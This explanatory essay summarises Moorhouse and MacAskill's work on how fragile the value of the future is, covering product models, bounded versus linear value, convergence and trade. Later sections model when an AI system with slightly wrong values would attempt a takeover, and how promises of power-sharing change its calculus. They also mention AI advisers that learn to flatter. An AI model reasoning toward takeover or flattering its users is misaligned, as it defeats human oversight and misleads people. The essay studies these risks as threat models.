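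### A scale for whole futures

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) propose a scale on which near-term extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1. "Best feasible" means at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Gambles define the values in between, so a future is worth 0.5 if having it for certain would be exactly as good as a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction. A *mostly-great* future is worth at least 0.5, and a *near-best* future, or eutopia, is worth at least 0.9.

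Moorhouse and MacAskill's example of a pleasant future is a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people at a time live happy and free lives, bargaining has replaced war, and animals suffer very little. Most of us would rather have this for certain than take a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction, so we seem to think it is worth more than 0.1 on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. According to *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of their essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill share this intuition but conclude that it is mistaken.

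Their scale scores futures by whichever moral view is correct, or by what someone would value after long reflection, which is not quite the same as true utility. A future can therefore lose most of its worth even if everyone in it is satisfied, and an AI system that perfectly served people with mistaken values would share their mistakes.

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how many futures would be mostly great if humanity survived but made no serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcome. They call a moral view *fussy* if it implies that very few of these futures (say, less than 1%) would be mostly great, and *easygoing* if it implies that many would be.

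### Single mistakes that could cost most of the value

Their case for fussiness includes a list of decisions that a rich and peaceful civilization could get wrong without noticing. For many of these decisions, every option would be a disaster on some reasonable view.

| Matter | One choice | The opposite choice |
|---|---|---|
| Population | A few very happy people, a huge loss if total wellbeing is what counts | A vast number of modestly happy people, worth little if only wellbeing above a high threshold counts |
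| Digital minds | People own them like software, a grave wrong if they have moral status | They get full voting rights and soon outnumber humans, a disaster if human values have special importance |
| Wellbeing | Constant bliss without knowledge or friendship, nearly worthless if those goods matter | Rich lives full of striving, a waste of resources if only pleasant experience matters |
| Space | People settle every galaxy they can reach, a catastrophe on some environmentalist views | People leave most of space as a nature reserve, a huge loss if flourishing lives are better than barren rock |

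The list also includes how to weigh suffering against happiness, whether to discount the future, and how long to reflect before settling on any values. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that most moral views regard the present world as deeply flawed, often because of a single issue such as factory farming or abortion. Serious moral flaws are therefore common, even though the people responsible often don't see them.

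Questions such as the voting rights of digital minds are a difficult test for AI systems that learn values from people. Grace's optimism depends on these systems having enormous numbers of examples, but few people have any opinion on such questions, so examples are scarce where the stakes might be highest.

### Value as a product of factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill model these mistakes by treating the value of a future as a product, as in Yudkowsky's examples. Their factors are fairly independent, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. The table compares the product with the average for several sets of scores.

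| Scores | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Five factors at 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Twenty factors at 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| Twenty factors at 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99, 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.02 |

The last row comes from Forethought's *Better Futures*, the essay series that includes *No Easy Eutopia*. Five of the six factors multiply to 0.71, but the sixth scores 0.03. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to a person who has money, friends and good physical health but is severely depressed. With twenty factors, a future keeps half its value only if each scores around 0.97.

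Forethought, a research organisation, also considers what happens if each factor takes a random value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth 0.03, and a future better than three quarters of the others is worth 0.034. The next table extends the calculation to other numbers of factors, taking the 99.99th percentile as the best feasible future and counting a future as mostly great if it achieves at least half that value.

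| Number of factors | Average value | Best feasible value | Share of futures that are mostly great |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 16% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.08% |

Five factors are therefore enough to make a view fussy by Moorhouse and MacAskill's 1% standard.

### Objections to the product model

The result depends heavily on the number of factors, which nobody has derived from anything. Suppose wellbeing is one factor with a score of 0.9, and someone divides it into four questions. If each question also gets 0.9, the contribution of wellbeing falls to 0.66, although nothing about the future has changed. Each question would have to score 0.974 to keep the total the same. A critic could fairly say that the model produces near-total loss because its users chose a long list and gave every item a mediocre score.

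The factors may also be correlated. A society that thinks carefully about digital minds would probably also think carefully about population. In the extreme case where all five factors always have the same score, the average value of the future rises from 0.03 to 0.17, and the share of futures that are mostly great rises from 0.6% to 13%. A well-trained AI system might likewise score well on most factors, though a flaw in its training could lower many scores at once.

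Using products to measure how much a future loses has a further problem. Taking the twentieth root of a product of twenty factors leaves the ranking of futures unchanged, but it raises the worth of a future with twenty scores of 0.9 from 0.12 to 0.9. The two versions disagree only about gambles. Under the product, a 13% chance of a perfect future and an 87% chance of extinction is better than that future. Under the root, such a gamble is better only if the chance of perfection is above 90%. Both versions are consistent with the observation that goods like happiness and freedom need each other, so that observation can't settle which version is right.

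In both versions, a score of exactly zero on any factor makes the total value zero, so the product model supports Yudkowsky's point about losing something essential. It gives much weaker support to the claim that many slight shortfalls add up to a disaster.

### When an AI system controls 90% of the resources

The loss also depends on whether twice as many resources, used equally well, would be twice as good. Suppose an AI system with slightly wrong values controls 90% of everything that anyone will ever be able to use. People control the other 10% and use it perfectly. If each unit of the AI system's resources produces a fraction a of what the best use would produce by people's standards, the future contains as much good as if people had used

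R = 0.1 + 0.9a

of all resources in the best way. The table shows the value of this future, as a share of the best possible, for three ways in which value might grow with R.

| Worth of the AI system's use of resources (a) | Linear: R | Diminishing: √R | Bounded: 1 − exp(−50R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the best use | 91% | 95% | 100% |
| 50% of the best use | 55% | 74% | 100% |
| Nothing | 10% | 32% | 99% |

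On the bounded view, people get nearly everything they could want from their own 10%, even if the AI system fills the rest of the universe with paperclips. But they need enough resources to get near the ceiling. If they controlled only 1% and the AI system's share was worthless, the future would be worth 39% on the bounded view, 10% on the diminishing view and 1% on the linear view.

Linear views, on which value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, are the most demanding. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. The resources must also go to the right use. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it likely that a few uses of matter and energy produce far more value per unit than nearly all others, so an AI system with slightly different aims would usually achieve only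 a small share of the value its resources could produce.

Their evidence is suggestive at best. They point out that wealth and city sizes are distributed in this lopsided way, and they cite a survey in which more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Neither finding tells us much about what advanced civilizations could do with galaxies.

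### Why a ceiling on value may not help

A ceiling on value makes the future much safer only if it is fairly low and applies to the difference that humanity makes. Suppose instead that the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, and that alien civilizations already account for most of that value. Humanity's contribution is then so small that, over the range humanity can affect, value rises almost in proportion to the resources used well. Using 10% of the available resources well would achieve about 10% of the possible improvement, just as on a linear view.

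The result also depends on how bad things are counted. Let g be the share of resources that produces good things, b the share that produces equally intense bad things, and f the bounded function from the table. We could subtract before applying f, giving f(g − b), or apply f to each separately, giving f(g) − f(b). Suppose people use their 10% of resources well, while the AI system uses 2% of all resources to create suffering and the rest of its share produces nothing of value. Subtracting first gives f(0.08), or 98% of the best possible value, while applying f separately gives 0.99 − 0.63, or 36%.

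With a lower ceiling, the second method becomes very strict. If a common-sense utopia around one star gets halfway to the ceiling, then suffering throughout one star system also gets halfway to its own limit. A civilization spread over the whole reachable universe would therefore fail to be mostly great if it used just one part in 10²² of its resources for bad things.

Subtracting first avoids this but also gives odd results. A million galaxies of happiness and a million of suffering would cancel out, and adding a utopia around one more star would make the total mostly great. In the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, one reader suggests multiplying average welfare by a function of population that levels off. MacAskill agrees that this would stop a small change from having such a large effect, but thinks it would probably still favour near-term extinction. If the value of a future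 has an upper limit but no lower limit, a small risk of a terrible future outweighs a large chance of a wonderful one.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views are a small and implausible minority. But they considered only views that can compare all futures and put numbers on them, and many people's values probably don't allow this.

### When nobody knows which view is right

Nobody can be sure how value adds up. Averaging across different views requires a common scale, and the choice of scale can change which option is preferred. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two options. The cautious one gives a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious one gives a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia.

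Moorhouse and MacAskill consider three moral views that are equally likely to be correct. Common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on an unbounded view and 0.8 on two views that cap how good a future can be. Dystopia is worth −1 on the unbounded view and one of the capped views, but −10,000 on the other, which has no real limit on how bad a future can be. If extinction is 0 and the best future is 1 on every view, the cautious option averages about 0.53 and the ambitious one about −333. If we instead adjust each view's scale so that its values vary equally across possible futures, the two options are nearly equal. Moorhouse and MacAskill also try matching the views on comparisons where the views seem to agree, which strongly favours the ambitious option.

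They find the last two approaches more plausible than the first, and both give the unbounded view more influence over choices between good futures. But they don't draw a firm conclusion about which option is better, and the example gives little reason to draw one.

### Convergence on better values

A small target may not be hard to hit if people aim at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, the companion essay, points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common. Similarly, the future could be near-best on a fussy view if most people with power came to accept the right values and wanted to act on them. This would have to happen before some early decision put the best outcomes out of reach.

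Advanced AI might help by correcting factual mistakes and errors of reasoning, which probably cause much of today's moral disagreement. It could also let people explore more arguments than anyone has so far. But people may choose AI advisers that share their outlook, as politicians tend to do with human advisers, and may ignore advice they dislike. If the AI advisers have learned slightly wrong values, or learned to flatter, more reflection could take people further from the truth.

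People agree today about health and wealth largely because these are useful for almost any goal. Forethought expects this agreement to break down once technology lets people pursue their final goals directly. It compares moral reflection to a walk in which two people start in the same place and head in slightly different directions. They are still close after ten metres but may be very far apart after 100 miles. In a simple random-walk version, 100 times as much reflection puts them about ten times as far apart. But the model assumes that good arguments don't pull people towards the same place, which optimists about convergence would dispute.

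If there are objective moral truths, they might lead people to agree, but they might also seem so strange that people wouldn't want to act on them. If there are no such truths, people have less reason to agree on details. Even classical utilitarians would have to agree on what perfect pleasure is and which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently.

Carlsmith is somewhat more hopeful. His best guess is that slightly different versions of the same person would often reach the same values after reflection.

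Great wealth might make people more generous, since their selfish wants are easier to satisfy than their wish to improve the world. Forethought finds only limited support for this in the behaviour of the very rich. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away roughly $50 billion a year, or 6% of that yield. Some people may also have unlimited selfish wants, such as owning as many galaxies as possible.

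In an earlier book, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. After considering convergence and trade, he raised this to 5–10%. These are personal judgements, but they show that someone can believe few possible futures come close to the best one and still expect to achieve some of that value.

### Trade between different values

Trade could save much of the value even if people's values don't converge, as long as some people with the right values have something to offer. Forethought imagines that most people want a common-sense utopia and a small minority want as much happiness as possible. If the majority got the Milky Way and the minority got all the other galaxies, each group would get nearly everything it wants.

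This works because the majority's wishes are easy to satisfy. But when both sides value resources linearly, they gain from trade only if they can find a *hybrid good*, a use of resources that both value highly. For example, people who care about bliss and people who care about wisdom might agree to create beings who have both.

Suppose an AI system has 90% of the resources and people have 10%. Both have linear values, and each regards the other's favourite use of resources as worthless. Without trade, people get 10% of the best possible value. If a hybrid use is worth a fraction h of each side's favourite use, with h between 50% and 90%, people can get at most 0.1h/(1 − h) of that value without making the AI system worse off.

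| Worth of the hybrid use to each side (h) | Most that people can get |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 60% | 15% |
| 80% | 40% |
| 90% | 90% |

People would get these amounts only if they kept all the gains from the trade, which is unlikely because the AI system has the stronger position. A mediocre compromise therefore helps very little, while an excellent one can save most of the value. Forethought doubts that excellent hybrids are common among linear views, because each view probably wants something very specific. Similar values may even make trade harder. Two people who care deeply about worship but believe in different gods might have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

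Trade also requires agreements that both sides can enforce. Very capable AI might make such contracts easier to write and monitor, but an AI system that can take people's 10% has no need to buy it. Trade among humans can also fail if power is concentrated, because the few who hold it may not include anyone with the right values. A majority could also ban something that a minority values enormously. Bargaining may also get harder over time, because people who have already satisfied their modest wishes may want galaxies for their own sake.

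Bargaining could cause harm if people make threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat animals unless he gives her some of his resources. Suppose people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out the worst possible threats and use the rest perfectly. If good and bad things count equally, the future is still worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 98% as much as the best possible future. If bad things count 100 times as much, it is worth 0.99 − 1 = −1%, which is slightly worse than extinction.

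Forethought thinks that if people carry out even a modest number of threats, trade is likely to produce a mostly-great future only on a narrow range of bounded views. If people can prevent threats, trade could produce one on all the bounded views Forethought considers, and would probably fail only on linear views.

### Many powerful agents

Carlsmith doesn't find a strong argument for the common intuition that value is safer when many agents share power than when one agent has it all. Suppose nine AI systems each control 10% of the resources, instead of one system controlling 90%. If one makes paperclips, another staples and another thumbtacks, all nine shares may be worthless to people, in which case the linear value of the future is still 10%. More agents raise the chance that one has exactly the right values, but that chance may remain small if value is fragile.

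Carlsmith takes seriously two ideas about powerful agents. They might limit one another and so never optimize to the extreme, but he can't find a compelling example of this. Their interaction might also produce something healthier than any of them intended, but he can't explain why that would make the future better by anyone else's standards.

A balance of power may still protect people's share. A selfish individual today controls almost nothing compared with everyone else, but laws and social norms usually stop others from taking that person's home. If similar rules survived among AI systems, people could keep their 10%. This would be enough on a bounded view, but it would not make the other 90% valuable.

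Competition could also erode good values. In a talk, Carlsmith warned that even if developers solve the technical problem of alignment, values such as beauty or the prevention of suffering may lose out to "locust-like" ones that favour growth and power for their own sake. The danger depends partly on whether those who settle a region of space can defend it. One commenter estimated a chance of around 80% that defenders have the advantage, which would leave perhaps 20% of the value at risk if nobody acted against agents with locust-like values.

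### Niceness and power-sharing

An AI system that cares even a little about people's wishes, which Carlsmith calls *niceness*, might leave them a galaxy. That would be enough for people who are easy to satisfy, but people with linear values, who value each additional galaxy as much as the first, would still lose almost everything. For a good outcome, the system must also care enough for it to affect its decisions, and must understand what people want without substituting its own preferences.

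Human niceness toward AI systems matters too, because how much a system values a human-run future affects whether it tries to take over. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to the system and a failed one 0. If a human-run future is worth close to 0 to the system, even a small chance of success makes an attempt worthwhile. Carlsmith suggests people could reduce this incentive by sharing power, through institutions and commitments that make cooperation acceptable to the system even if people don't care about its values for their own sake.

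Suppose people promise the system 10% of all resources. By the three curves in the earlier table, that is worth 10%, 32% or 99% as much to the system as a successful takeover, depending on whether its values are linear, diminishing or bounded. Attempting a takeover is the better option only if the chance of success is higher than that percentage. If the system thinks there is only a 50% chance that people will keep their promise, and it would get nothing if they broke it, these thresholds fall by half. The promise therefore has to be credible, and it works best on systems whose wishes are easy to satisfy.

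A system that could take over easily and with near certainty might do so even if a human-run future already offered it 99% of what it wanted. Carlsmith uses this case to show that the argument for expecting a takeover here doesn't depend on fragile value. Sharing power helps most while a takeover attempt could still fail, or if the system objects to the steps a takeover would require.

### Good futures with low scores

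A fussy view also makes it harder to decide what to work on. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and the future is worth 0.1 on average if it does. Making survival certain would add 0.02 to the expected value, while doubling the worth of the surviving futures would add 0.08. This is part of why Forethought sees more to gain from improving the future than from ensuring survival, though it leaves open which is easier.

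A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* objects that if value is the product of many factors, fixing a few of them achieves almost nothing. With twenty factors at 0.5, the future is worth about one millionth of its maximum, and raising one factor to 1 only makes it two millionths. On this view, efforts to improve the future matter most if value isn't so fragile. MacAskill replies that the same improvement matters much more when there are few factors. With five at 0.5, it would raise the total from 0.03 to 0.06. An improvement would matter even more if society had already got everything else right, or if one change improved many factors together.

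Readers may also infer too much from a low score. In *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns that a future worth only 0.00001 on this scale could still contain far more joy, freedom and discovery than all of history so far. Another participant suggests reliably improving the society we have instead of aiming for a best future we will probably never reach. Moorhouse hopes that both approaches would recommend similar things in practice, such as preventing extreme concentrations of power.

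Very different futures can therefore get similarly low scores. On the unbounded view in Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, common-sense utopia, which has a hundred billion happy people alive at a time, scores 0.0001, and a universe of paperclips with nobody in it would score about 0. When Yudkowsky claimed that a future with the wrong values would contain almost nothing of worth, he meant something much closer to the paperclip universe.
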